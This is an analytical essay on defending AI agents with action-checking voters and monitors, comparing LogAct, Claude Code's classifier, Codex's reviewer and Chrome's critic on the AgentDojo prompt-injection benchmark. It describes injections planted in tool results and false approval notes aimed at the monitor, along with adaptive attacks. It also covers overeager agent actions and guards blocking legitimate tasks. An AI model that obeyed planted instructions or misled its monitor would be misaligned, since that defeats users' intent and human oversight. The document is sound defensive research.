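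The gap between 74% and 4.4% comes largely from what the two studies counted. Hong and colleagues counted any check that a programmer could write, for agents with a short list of known tools. Yan studied an agent that can run almost any command, and excluded checks that needed new code, such as a program that scans commits for passwords. Yan's files also came mostly from recent, little-known projects, and the search found only about two-thirds of the rules in them. An airline could therefore enforce most of its policy with simple code, while a developer who relies on Claude Code's built-in rules leaves most written instructions for a model to interpret. Both the agent and Claude Code's classifier read CLAUDE.md, so an instruction such as "never commit secrets" can influence the classifier's vote even though no fixed rule enforces it.

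### Evidence for an LLM judge

An LLM judge needs evidence to interpret a request, but text that informs it can also mislead it. Four systems have settled this trade-off differently:

| Voter | Evidence it receives | Evidence withheld |
|---|---|---|
| LogAct's LLM voter | The user's request, proposed actions, their results and the rule-based voter's vote | Direct access to the environment |
| Codex's reviewer | User messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and results, and the request for approval | The agent's hidden reasoning |
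| Claude Code's classifier | User messages, tool calls, CLAUDE.md and some facts about the repository | The agent's prose and tool results |
| Chrome's User Alignment Critic | The user's goal and metadata about the proposed action | Unfiltered web content |

LogAct's voter can use the results of earlier actions to check where a value came from. If the user asks the agent to pay the electricity bill, the company's account number may appear only in the bill, and a voter that has read the bill can compare that number with the one in the payment. LogAct's voter also receives the rule-based voter's verdict, which shows that something about the action looked suspicious but makes the two votes less independent.

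The disadvantage is that those same results can carry planted instructions, which reach the voter even if it is barred from the environment. Balakrishnan and colleagues told the voter that results might contain injections, but an attacker who knew about the voter could still address it directly, for example with a false note that the user had approved a transfer.

Codex's reviewer has similar exposure. It can also make read-only checks to fill gaps in its evidence, though OpenAI says it rarely does. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands the user had not approved. They do not say whether text in tool results misled it.

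Claude Code's classifier avoids much of this risk because the harness removes tool results before the classifier sees the conversation. The harness also removes the agent's prose, so the agent cannot persuade the classifier with a claim such as "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier". Some hostile text could still reach the classifier if the agent copied it into a command. The main drawback is that the classifier loses information about where a value came from. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", which the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found that job in a search or invented it.

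Anthropic compared this design with two alternatives. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results worsened performance on a set of overeager actions, perhaps because a longer record is harder to read and gives the agent's own account more influence. Showing the classifier only tool calls, without the user's messages, produced the fewest false negatives but also blocked actions that users had plainly requested, because the classifier's input no longer included those requests. Anthropic published no figures for the alternatives, and its set of real overeager actions contained only 52 examples, so a few actions could have decided the comparison.

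*The Window Is in the Reasoning* offers some independent support for judging an agent's actions rather than its words. The study tested whether monitors could detect that an agent would follow a planted instruction while it was still reasoning. In the six settings that allowed a direct comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scored on average 0.09 below the performance ceiling when it read the agent's reasoning, and 0.02 below when it read simulations of the tool calls the agent would go on to make. The simulations take a lot of compute, since each check requires generating several continuations of the agent's work and judging each one. A voter that waits until the agent proposes a tool call can read the actual call without running simulations.

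More evidence can help if the attacker does not control its source. In 2026, Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research attack the classifier, and then strengthened it mainly by supplying more context. The classifier's input now includes whether a repository is public or private before code is sent there, and which unsaved changes a destructive command might discard. Its miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic added new rules about handling data at the same time, so the extra context may not explain the whole drop.

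The voter also needs a way to distinguish the user's messages from another agent's instructions. When one agent delegates work to another, the first agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages in the second agent's conversation. An instruction that goes beyond what the user asked for would then look like a user request. Claude Code therefore runs its classifier when the first agent delegates the work, while the user's real messages are still available for comparison.

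Earlier actions can matter as much as earlier messages. Reading a file of passwords, encoding it and sending some encoded data to a website may each look harmless, but together they leak the passwords. Yang's system keeps a record of the session and checks it for seven such sequences.

Chrome's User Alignment Critic has the least evidence to work with. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes it as a separate model that reviews each action of Google's browser agent after the agent has planned it. The critic checks only whether the action serves the user's stated goal, and it can veto the action and send feedback to the planning model. It sees metadata but no unfiltered web content, so a malicious page cannot feed it instructions directly. Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context but argues that its job is also simpler. However, the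 critic may need the page's content to tell that an action is reasonable. A user who asks for a cheap flight has not mentioned creating an account, but the airline's site may require one. Parker reports no error rates, so it is unclear how often the critic blocks steps like this.

Chrome uses other safeguards alongside the critic. A related component, also shielded from web content, decides which sites are relevant to the task, and the design limits the agent to reading from or acting on those sites. When the model writes a web address itself, a fixed check allows only known public addresses, because a made-up one could carry private data to an attacker. Chrome also asks the user before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as those of banks.

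### An address the user never named

Suppose a user tells a coding agent, "Send the March report to the auditors, as the handbook describes." The agent finds an upload address in the company handbook and posts the report there. The user never typed the address, but the action is what they wanted. In a hostile version of the task, an attacker has changed the address in the handbook.

An allowlist handles both versions correctly if someone has already added the auditors' address. OpenAI uses a list of expected destinations for its own Codex agents and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Such a list works better for addresses that agents use every week than for one they use once a year. A guard model that looks for harmful content can't tell the two versions apart, because the report is the same in both.

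Claude Code's classifier sees the user's request, the command that opened the handbook and the command that posts the report. It does not see the address in the handbook, so it cannot check whether the agent copied it correctly, and the two versions look almost identical. Anthropic defends withholding file contents with the example of a file containing an instruction to post the user's passwords to a website for "validation". The classifier can reject that without reading the file, because sending passwords to an outside address is wrong whatever prompted it. That argument is weaker here, because the user asked the agent to send the report.

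Under the default settings, the classifier would probably block both the attack and the legitimate upload. It treats an upload to any destination outside the user's list of trusted systems as a possible leak, and Anthropic has made leaking data a "hard deny", which the user's intent cannot override. A developer can allow the legitimate upload by adding the address to the trusted list.

Putting the address in CLAUDE.md would at least let the classifier see it, but that file is often in the project's repository, where anyone who can edit the project could change it. Anthropic refuses to load the classifier's own settings from project files because a repository could then supply its own rules for approving actions, and CLAUDE.md carries some of the same risk.

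LogAct's voter would see the handbook's text and could approve the legitimate upload. If an attacker altered the handbook, the voter would also see the attacker's address there, and it would look as authoritative as the real one. The voter has a better chance of catching a false address that comes from an unrelated email, since the user mentioned only the handbook.

Cases like this are probably common. *AgentDyn* (2026) points out that most instructions in outside material are harmless and useful, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. Current benchmarks rarely include such instructions, so a defence can appear secure by holding the agent to the user's original instructions, and the benchmarks won't show how much real work this prevents.

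The harness can preserve the useful evidence by giving the voter a record of where the address came from and withholding the surrounding text. For example, it could report that the address matches one in the handbook, a file the user had mentioned. An attacker cannot put a persuasive argument into such a label. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) uses records of an agent's execution in a related way, to block tool calls that the user's prompt did not authorise. It excludes ambiguous requests, such as "pay the bill" when there are several invoices. Knowing the source of each invoice would not reveal which one the user meant.

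Matching an exact address is easy, but Hong and colleagues note that information is difficult to track strictly because it can also pass indirectly. The label fails if the attacker has changed the handbook, because the false address then carries the same label as the real one. The company has to prevent that attack by controlling who can edit the handbook.

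## How several votes become one decision

When one voter approves an action and another rejects it, the Decider needs a rule to settle the disagreement. The same two votes can block a deletion under one rule and allow it under another.

### Four decision rules

Balakrishnan and colleagues name four rules for LogAct:

- *on_by_default* runs every action without waiting for votes.
- *first_voter* follows whichever voter decides first.
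- *boolean_OR* runs an action if either voter approves it.
- *AND* runs an action only if both voters approve it.

With two voters, A and B, the rules give these outcomes:

| A's vote | B's vote | Run by default | First voter decides (A is first) | Run if either approves | Run only if both approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | Run | Run | Run | Run |
| Approve | Reject | Run | Run | Run | Block |
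| Reject | Approve | Run | Block | Run | Block |
| Reject | Reject | Run | Block | Block | Block |

A veto normally means that one party's refusal is final. Two voters each have a veto if both must approve an action. If one approval is enough, neither has a veto, because either voter can authorise an action alone and the Decider blocks it only when both reject it. LogAct's best-known result used the one-approval rule, so its LLM voter could override a rejection by the rule-based voter.

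Access control, the part of computer security concerned with who may do what, has less ambiguous names for these rules. Ramli, Nielson and Nielson list "permit-overrides" and "deny-overrides" among the standard ways of combining policies in XACML, a language for writing access rules. Permit-overrides corresponds to "either approves" and deny-overrides to "both must approve".

The names of these rules also help describe what happens when a vote is missing. Under permit-overrides, according to Axiomatics' *Combining algorithms*, one permit decides the outcome even if another policy returns no usable answer. Under the same rule, a LogAct Decider could run an action that voter A approved while voter B is down. If A rejected it, the Decider would have to wait for B.

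### The error rates of a pair

Suppose voter A rejects a share *a* of harmful actions and a share *α* of safe ones. Voter B upholds a share *b* of A's correct rejections and a share *β* of its wrongful ones. If either voter's approval is enough for an action to run, the pair blocks a share *ab* of harmful actions and *αβ* of safe ones. Neither share can exceed A's rate, so B can undo A's wrongful rejections but cannot block a harmful action that A approved.

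If both must approve, B's vote changes the outcome only for actions that A approved. Of those, B rejects a share *b′* of the harmful ones and *β′* of the safe ones, so the pair blocks these as well as everything A rejected. The table applies both rules to invented voters with *a* = 90%, *α* = 10%, *b* = 90%, *β* = 20%, *b′* = 60% and *β′* = 5%.

| Voters and rule | Harmful actions blocked | Safe actions blocked |
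|---|---|---|
| A alone | *a* = 90% | *α* = 10% |
| A and B, either approval is enough | *ab* = 81% | *αβ* = 2% |
| A and B, both must approve | *a* + (1 − *a*)*b′* = 96% | *α* + (1 − *α*)*β′* = 14.5% |

With the same two voters, allowing an action if either approves raises the share of harmful actions that get through from 10% to 19%, while requiring both to approve lowers it to 4%. Requiring both also blocks more safe actions, and requiring only one blocks fewer.

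Using B's overall error rate in this calculation would underestimate how many safe actions the pair blocks. In this invented example, B rejects 6.5% of all safe actions. Multiplying that by A's 10% gives 0.65%, a third of the true figure. The estimate is too low because B is more likely to reject a safe action, such as a payment to a new account, when A has rejected it.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested the AgentTrust system's 174 fixed rules and five LLM judges on labelled agent actions. The rules and a DeepSeek judge each raised false alarms on 17 of the 246 harmless actions (7%). Six of these actions were the same, so the judge shared 35% of the rules' false alarms. All six resembled data leaks or network probing. The other four judges shared at most one false alarm with the rules. Six cases are too few for a precise rate, but the difference between judges shows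 how much *β* can depend on the choice of second voter.

### Why voters make the same mistakes

For two voters with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ on the same kind of action, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the share of actions that both get wrong as

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, *ρ* is zero and only the product remains. With error rates of 10% and 5%, independent voters are both wrong 0.5% of the time. If B errs only where A also errs, the figure is 5%, ten times higher, although neither voter has become less accurate.

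The decision rule determines which shared errors do damage. If both voters must approve an action, a harmful one gets through only when both miss it, so the second voter adds no protection where their misses overlap. If one approval is enough, a useful action is blocked only when both voters raise a false alarm, so shared false alarms do the damage. Shared misses help under this rule, because a harmful action gets through when either voter misses it. If voter A misses 10% of harmful actions and voter B misses 5%, together they let through 14.5% when their misses are independent, but only 10% when A also misses everything B misses.

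Yang's main results concern shared misses. Of the 1,119 actions in the study, 560 should have been blocked:

| Pair | Missed by each voter alone | Missed by both | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two LLM judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 5.2% | 1.1% |
| Fixed rules and an LLM judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.3% | 1.4% |

Yang also converts each pair's result into an equivalent number of independent voters by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the voters' average (geometric mean) miss rate. Two LLM judges were equivalent to about 1.2 to 1.4 independent voters, and the rules with one judge to about 1.9 to 2.1. This favours pairing different kinds of voter when both must approve, but neither these figures nor Yang's formal tests establish that rules and judges fail independently.

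The advantage also shrank on unfamiliar material. The rules had not been designed to cover cloud systems, and they missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in a collection about them. On 598 risky shell snippets from another research team, every voter missed most cases, and the rules' misses overlapped much more with the judges'. None of the tests involved an attacker who adapted to the voters, and such an attacker would look for actions that both the rules and the judges miss.

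Making one voter more accurate does not always improve the combined decision. When Yang added rules for cloud systems, the rule set's own miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting escalations to a human as misses. But every panel of three judges had already caught the actions that the new rules caught, so the new rules added no protection when combined with a panel.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In Yang's study, an OpenAI judge paired with a DeepSeek judge was equivalent to about 1.3 independent voters, no better than two judges from one company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did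 more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Voters can only approve or reject, so the 60% figure cannot be read as the rate at which two voters err together. The results do suggest that better models will not automatically make more independent mistakes.

Gorbett and colleagues found that lower correlation between voters' errors may bring little benefit. They trained classifiers to read true-or-false verdicts from the internal activity of 15 open models. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly. If a second voter from a different family makes more mistakes overall, that can cancel the benefit of making different ones.

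Adding more models has similar limits. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. By a standard formula for correlated samples, *k* voters with average correlation *φ* carry as much information as *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) independent ones, so these nine were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent voters. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time.

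Correlations between pairs of voters can also understate how often a whole panel fails. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models and found that pairwise correlations understated this rate by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3 in areas such as open-ended mathematics and code.

A voter may also use the same model as the agent it judges, as LogAct's LLM voter did. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rate an action as safer when they treat it as their own. In one setting, this made a model five times more likely to approve a code patch that followed a prompt injection. The bias was strongest when a model judged something it had just generated. Presenting the action to the voter as another agent's work should reduce the bias, but the voter would still share the agent's gaps in knowledge.

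Even very different models can make the same error if they rely on the same evidence. In the earlier handbook example, two LLM voters that had both read the altered address might both approve the upload. Voters can also make the same error because an action is hard to judge. Yang estimated that difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the excess shared misses among LLM judges, depending on how it was measured.

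### Claude Code's two-stage classifier

Claude Code's classifier, as Anthropic described it in March 2026, uses one model in two stages under the "either approves" rule. The first stage answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it approves the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons about the same evidence and makes the final decision.

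Anthropic published error rates for the first stage alone and for both stages together. The last column, calculated from those rates, shows the share of first-stage flags that the second stage upheld.

| Test set | Type of error | First stage alone | Both stages | Flags upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% | 5% |
| 52 real overeager actions | False negatives | 6.6% | 17% | 89% |
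| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | False negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% | 96% |

For the false positives, *β* is 0.4/8.5, or about 5%. For the overeager actions, the first stage caught 93.4% and the two stages together caught 83%, so *b* is 83/93.4, or about 89%. For the data leaks, *b* is 94.3/98.2, or about 96%.

The second stage overturned about 95% of wrongful flags and about 11% of correct flags on overeager actions, despite using the same model and evidence as the first. The different instructions probably explain much of this. The first stage is designed to flag doubtful actions, so a more careful look can clear many of them. However, the second stage cannot correct a mistake caused by missing evidence, such as the contents of a file that neither stage can read.

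The value of this trade depends on how common harmful actions are. Suppose one action in a thousand is harmful and the overeager test set is typical of harmful actions. In 100,000 actions, the second stage would prevent about 8,100 wrongful blocks and let through about 10 more harmful actions. If one action in ten were harmful, it would prevent about 7,300 wrongful blocks and let through about 1,000 more harmful actions.

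The estimate for overeager actions is very uncertain because it rests on 52 cases. A 17% miss rate means nine missed actions, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% means three or four missed actions, so the whole increase comes from five or six. The set is small because the agent had to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone had to notice. It excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to catch.

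The figure from the 1,000 synthetic leaks is more precise, but it applies to a different kind of harm that is easier to recognise. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) later tested the classifier on requests that deliberately left the limits of the user's permission unclear.

The two-stage design also saves computing time. The first stage produces a single token, the smallest unit of a model's output, and most actions never reach the second stage. LogAct's LLM voter likewise ran only after the rule-based voter had rejected an action. Under "either approves", this shortcut cannot change the outcome, because one approval is enough. It would be unsafe if both voters had to approve.

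### Choosing a rule

"Both must approve" suits a prohibition that no other voter may override. Claude Code's settings include blocking rules of varying strictness. According to Anthropic's documentation, a *permissions.deny* rule blocks a matching action before the classifier sees it, and a company can set such rules centrally so that developers cannot override them. Inside the classifier, *hard_deny* rules, such as the one against leaking data, are also unconditional, although a model still has to judge whether they apply. A listed exception or a specific request overrides a *soft_deny* rule. For example, "force-push this branch" can override a block on force-pushing.

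A company that relies on *soft_deny* for a firm boundary may be disappointed, because a developer's own list of exceptions can override it.

LogAct's "either approves" setup has the same weakness. Balakrishnan and colleagues argue that rule-based voters can give hard guarantees for well-defined properties. Those guarantees disappear once an LLM voter can override the rules. A rule might reject every attempt to delete the final March report, but an attacker who persuades the LLM voter can still get it deleted.

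Hard prohibitions have to be precise because no other voter can correct their mistakes, and the mistakes add up. If five voters must all approve an action, and each independently rejects 2% of safe actions, together they block almost 10% of safe actions.

"Either approves" works well when a cautious filter votes first and a better-informed voter reviews what it blocks. In the earlier example of an email assistant, the voter wrongly blocked an email to the accountant's new address. A filter that flags every unfamiliar address would make the same mistake, but an LLM voter that had read the user's message about the change could correct it. The filter must catch nearly everything harmful, because any action it approves runs without further review.

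Some voters can also send an action to a person for review, and the decision rule has to cover that case. One of Yang's judges chose "review" for 47 of the 560 harmful actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if a review counted as stopping the action and 9.8% if it did not. The higher rate would therefore apply whenever nobody is available and the harness treats "review" as approval.

A developer can also combine the rules. The email assistant could have one voter that rejects any message containing a bank security code, another that flags unfamiliar recipients, and an LLM voter that reads the user's request. An email would go out only if the security-code voter and at least one of the other two approved it. The LLM voter could then let the invoices go to the accountant's new address, but it could not override the security-code voter.

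## The AgentDojo experiment behind the 3% figure

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested the "either approves" rule on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent simulated office software and hides an attacker's instructions in the data it reads. With a rule-based voter and an LLM voter, the attack success rate fell from 48.2% to 1.4%, a change far too large to be chance. The 3% drop in benign utility is much less certain, because it probably comes from a net loss of three tasks out of 97.

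### How AgentDojo works

Debenedetti and colleagues built four environments, each with its own data, such as emails or bank statements, and its own tools for reading and changing that data. A user task is a legitimate request, such as paying the bill in a certain file. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment, which produces 629 attack cases:

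| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Attack cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

A later version has 949 attack cases.

In an attack case, the benchmark plants the attacker's text somewhere the agent is likely to look while doing the user's task, such as inside the bill. After the run, one fixed program examines the agent's answer and compares the environment before and after to check whether the agent completed the user's task. Another checks whether the attacker achieved their goal. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

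An attack's success depends heavily on its wording. The most effective single wording was an "important message" telling the agent to carry out the attacker's task before the user's. It succeeded against GPT-4o in 45.8% of cases when it addressed "the model", but in only 23.7% when it wrongly called the model Claude. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore intended researchers to extend AgentDojo with attacks designed to beat each new defence, rather than treat it as a fixed test.

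Balakrishnan and colleagues report benign utility and ASR but not AgentDojo's third metric, utility under attack, which is the share of attack cases in which the agent still completes the user's task without harmful side effects. Their results therefore don't show how often the agent finished the user's task after a voter blocked an attack.

### What the voters changed

The experiment used an older model from 2024 with voters and a frontier model without them. The frontier model was current when the paper was submitted. Balakrishnan and colleagues name neither model.

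| Configuration | Benign utility | ASR | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, no voter | 81.4% | 48.2% | 6.7 s |
| Older model, rule-based voter | 49.5% | 1.4% | 10.6 s |
| Older model, rule-based voter and LLM override | 78.4% | 1.4% | 12.2 s |
| Frontier model, no voter | 91.8% | 0% | 13.3 s |

The rule-based voter alone stopped every unwanted action, but it also blocked so many useful ones that benign utility fell by about 32 points. Adding the LLM voter recovered 29 of those points without letting any more attacks succeed.

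One approval is enough to allow an action, so the LLM voter runs only after the rule-based voter has rejected the action. It can then override the rejection, for example when the user has just asked to pay a new landlord.

The LLM voter upheld enough of the rules' correct rejections to keep the attack success rate at 1.4%, even though almost half of the attacks succeeded against the same model when it acted as the agent. The rules' rejection and the injection warning in the voter's instructions probably helped. Debenedetti and colleagues had also written the benchmark's attacks to mislead the agent, not a voter.

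The experiment did not test the LLM voter on its own, so it is unclear how much protection it would have provided without the rules. The rules may have helped mainly by flagging suspicious actions for the LLM voter and reducing the number of model calls.

The remaining 1.4% of attacks succeeded through the model's reply alone, so there was no proposed action for a voter to reject. Debenedetti and colleagues describe such an attack, in which text in a hotel listing makes the model recommend that hotel. The 1.4% corresponds to 9 of the original 629 cases or 13 of the later 949.

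### Time, tokens and adding voters live

The average task took 82% longer with both voters than with none. Most of the increase came with the rule-based voter, which is surprising because checking a rule should be almost instant. In a separate test on a small programming task, voting and deciding took little time compared with the calls to the model. A likely explanation for the delay is that the agent needed extra model calls to find another approach after a rejection.

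The two-voter setup used 13% more tokens than the undefended model. The increase was small because the LLM voter ran only after a rejection and received the proposed actions and their results instead of the agent's full history.

Balakrishnan and colleagues also added the voters while an agent was working through AgentDojo tasks, with attacks injected at a rate of 10%:

- At the start, the agent had no defence. Utility was high, and every attack succeeded.
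- After 312 seconds, an administrator added the rule-based voter and switched the Decider to *first_voter*. The attacks stopped succeeding, but utility fell.
- After 655 seconds, an administrator added the LLM voter and switched to *boolean_OR*. Utility recovered, and the voters continued to block the attacks.

This run shows that policy entries can change an agent's protection without a restart. It is less useful as a measure of protection, because all the attacks succeeded at the start, while the same model resisted about half of them in the main test. The attacks in this run were probably few, or chosen because they worked.

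### Three tasks out of 97

The drop from 81.4% to 78.4% is 3.0 percentage points. In relative terms, the agent completed 3.7% fewer tasks.

The underlying counts can be worked out from the percentages. Benign utility is measured on user tasks without attacks, and AgentDojo has 97 of them. All four published figures match a whole number of tasks out of 97:

| Configuration | Published benign utility | Derived count |
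|---|---|---|
| Older model, no voter | 81.4% | 79 of 97 |
| Older model, rule-based voter | 49.5% | 48 of 97 |
| Older model, both voters | 78.4% | 76 of 97 |
| Frontier model, no voter | 91.8% | 89 of 97 |

An arbitrary percentage with one decimal place has only about a one in ten chance of matching a count out of 97, so four matches are strong evidence that 97 is the denominator. The numbers of attack cases do not fit, because no whole number out of 629 gives 49.5% and none out of 949 gives 81.4%. The match also suggests that each figure comes from a single run, since averages over several runs would often fall between the possible values. The paper does not report these counts, which are inferred from its percentages.

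On this reading, the two voters cost a net three tasks, from 79 to 76. If the two runs are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.814 × 0.186 / 97 + 0.784 × 0.216 / 97) ≈ 0.058.

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 11 percentage points. The result is therefore compatible with anything from a gain of 8 points to a loss of 14. Narrowing the margin to 3 points would take roughly 1,400 tasks in each configuration.

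Both runs used the same tasks, so a paired test, which considers only the tasks whose outcome changed, could be more sensitive. The evidence for a real loss would be strongest if three tasks went from success to failure when the voters were added and none went the other way. Even then, if the voters had no effect, all three changes would go in the same direction a quarter of the time (p = 0.25). If eight tasks had changed to failures and five to successes, p would be 0.58. Reaching the usual threshold of 0.05 would take at least six successes lost, even with no successes gained.

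Gains are plausible because Balakrishnan and colleagues found that the rule-based voter helped the agent complete some work by keeping it on course. Agents also vary from run to run. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, measured a benign utility of 83.0% for undefended GPT-4o on AgentDojo, with a spread of ±5.3 points. They then tested a filter that removes suspicious text from tool results, and found nine tasks where it appeared to make the agent fail in at least two of three runs. The filter was responsible for only two of these. In the other seven, it had kept everything the agent needed and the agent had simply made a mistake.

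Three lost tasks could easily arise in the same way. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the two voters reduced useful work at all, but it also doesn't rule out a loss several times larger than 3%. Its other comparisons are much clearer. With the rule-based voter alone, the agent completed a net 31 fewer tasks, a drop of 32 points with a margin of about 13, and the override recovered 28 of those tasks.

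### How far the result carries

The main weakness of the security result is that the rules were in effect written with knowledge of the attacks. Balakrishnan and colleagues created them by having an LLM examine the older model's runs on AgentDojo, and they call the low ASR unsurprising for that reason. A fairer test would have written the rules from some of the tasks and attacks and measured them on others. Without such a test, we can't tell how many unfamiliar attacks the rules would catch. The LLM voter can't stop the attacks they miss, because it reviews only actions the rules reject.

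Seeing the model's runs was enough to recognise the attacks, but the rules still blocked many legitimate actions.

The experiment also tested a narrower range of threats than LogAct is designed to handle. AgentDojo assumes that the user and model are trustworthy and that attacks come only through the environment. Its 74 tools are fixed functions, so the result is weak evidence about voters that judge generated code.

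The experiment added voters only to the older model. Without voters, the newer model completed 13 more tasks than the older model did with both voters and had a lower ASR, at zero, but took about a second longer per task. On this benchmark, a developer who could switch models would have gained more from switching than from adding voters. Voters could not have lowered the newer model's ASR any further, so they would have been useful only if they had helped it complete more tasks.

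Balakrishnan and colleagues answer that they chose the older model to show that LogAct can add safety to a model that had not been trained on AgentDojo's attacks, while keeping the loss of useful work and the extra time and tokens reasonable. The frontier model came out after AgentDojo, and its developers may have exposed it to the benchmark and probably prepared it for known attacks, so it may not do as well against new ones. This is a good reason to test voters on a vulnerable model, but the rules had also been prepared for the same attacks, so the experiment does not show that voters would handle a new attack better than the frontier model would.

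### Other guards on the same benchmark

LlamaFirewall, an earlier set of open-source guardrails from Meta, is one of several other systems with reported AgentDojo results. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes three guardrails: a detector for text that tries to manipulate the model, an auditor that reads the agent's reasoning for signs that its goal has changed, and a static analysis of generated code. *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the system reduced the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75% and utility from 47.7% to 42.7%. The detector alone reduced the attack success rate to 7.5% with little loss of utility.

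*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a LogAct voter. It trained a small language model to judge each tool call before it runs. The synthetic training examples paired a safe and an unsafe action that followed the same earlier steps, so the model had to judge the action and not just the situation.

*SecureGARD* (Xiong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of the same name that translates each tool call into a general type of action and applies fixed rules to mark it as ready, forbidden or waiting. For instance, sending a payroll file might have to wait until the agent has confirmed the recipient's address from the contact list. Xiong and colleagues derived additional rules from 40% of AgentDojo's user tasks and reserved half of the tasks for testing, a separation that LogAct's experiment lacked.

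| System | Agent's model | ASR without → with the system | Utility without → with the system | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogAct, two voters | Unnamed model from 2024 | 48.2% → 1.4% | 81.4% → 78.4% | −3.0 points |
| LlamaFirewall | Ten different models | 17.6% → 1.75% | 47.7% → 42.7% | −5.0 points |
| StepGuard | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 25.1% → 1.2% | 89.7% → 90.7% | +1.0 point |
| SecureGARD | GPT-4o-mini | 27.3% → 0% | 67.4% → 58.8% | −8.6 points |
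| SecureGARD | Qwen3.8-Flash | 2.8% → 0% | 87.3% → 61.4% | −25.9 points |

The last column can't be used to rank the systems, because the undefended agents' ASR ranged from 2.8% to 48.2%. *Cybersecurity for Agents* explains that LlamaFirewall's figures come from ten models. Weaker models among them would lower utility before any guard intervened. The studies also differ in their harnesses and in how much their defences had learned from AgentDojo itself.

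StepGuard appeared to improve benign utility, and two other guards tested with the same agent in the same study reached 92.8% and 93.0%, about three points above having no guard. Guards may sometimes help an agent recover from a bad step, but with 97 tasks, chance would also produce differences this small.

SecureGARD's results with Qwen3.8-Flash show that the trade-off can be very poor for a model that already resists most attacks. Removing the last 2.8% of successful attacks came with a loss of more than a quarter of all tasks.

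A system can also have an ASR of zero and still let some unwanted actions run. In 26 of 477 attack runs with GPT-4o-mini, SecureGARD let the agent carry out an action that served the attacker's goal, but none of these runs achieved the full goal. SecureGARD also altered suspicious tool results before the agent read them in 421 of the 477 runs, so its checks on actions provided only part of the protection.

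*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) inserts the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run, so the test doesn't depend on whether the model resists the attack. The system checks each action against the agent's permissions, the declared task and what the agent has already done. On AgentDojo, it reduced the success rate of data theft to zero, from between 75% and 100% depending on the environment. Utility across 949 pairs of tasks and attacks was 8.6 points lower in one setting and 13.9 points lower in another.

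### Flaws in the scoring

Bhagwatkar and colleagues found two faults in how AgentDojo measures useful work. One is that the planted text in some attack cases replaces information the agent needs, such as the amount on a bill. The agent then cannot complete the task even if it ignores the attack. This lowers utility under attack but not benign utility, so it does not affect LogAct's 3% figure.

Some of the programs that check user tasks are also too strict. In one Slack task, the agent must summarise an article and send the summary to a colleague. The check requires the colleague's inbox to contain exactly one new message, so an agent that sends the right summary and a second message fails. This fault can lower benign utility, because an agent that changes its approach after a block might do the job correctly but leave an extra message behind. Correcting both faults raised undefended GPT-4o's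 utility under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%.

A more serious problem for the security figures is that AgentDojo's standard attacks are weak. Bhagwatkar and colleagues' filter reduced the ASR of these attacks to zero. The researchers then tried harder attacks on the Slack tasks, disguising the instructions as trustworthy background information. Where that failed, a language model revised the attack up to ten times using feedback from the defence. ASR rose from 0% to 30% against the filter, and from 8% to 75.5% against another defence, PromptArmor. The LogAct experiment included no attacks that adapted to its voters.

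### AgentDyn and longer tasks

AgentDojo's user tasks are also unusually easy to defend. According to *AgentDyn*, only 6 of the 97 require the agent to change its plan in response to something it finds while working. In the others, a defence can hold the agent to the user's original request with little loss of useful work. The same restriction could stop a real assistant from logging in at a checkout with a one-time code from the user's inbox.

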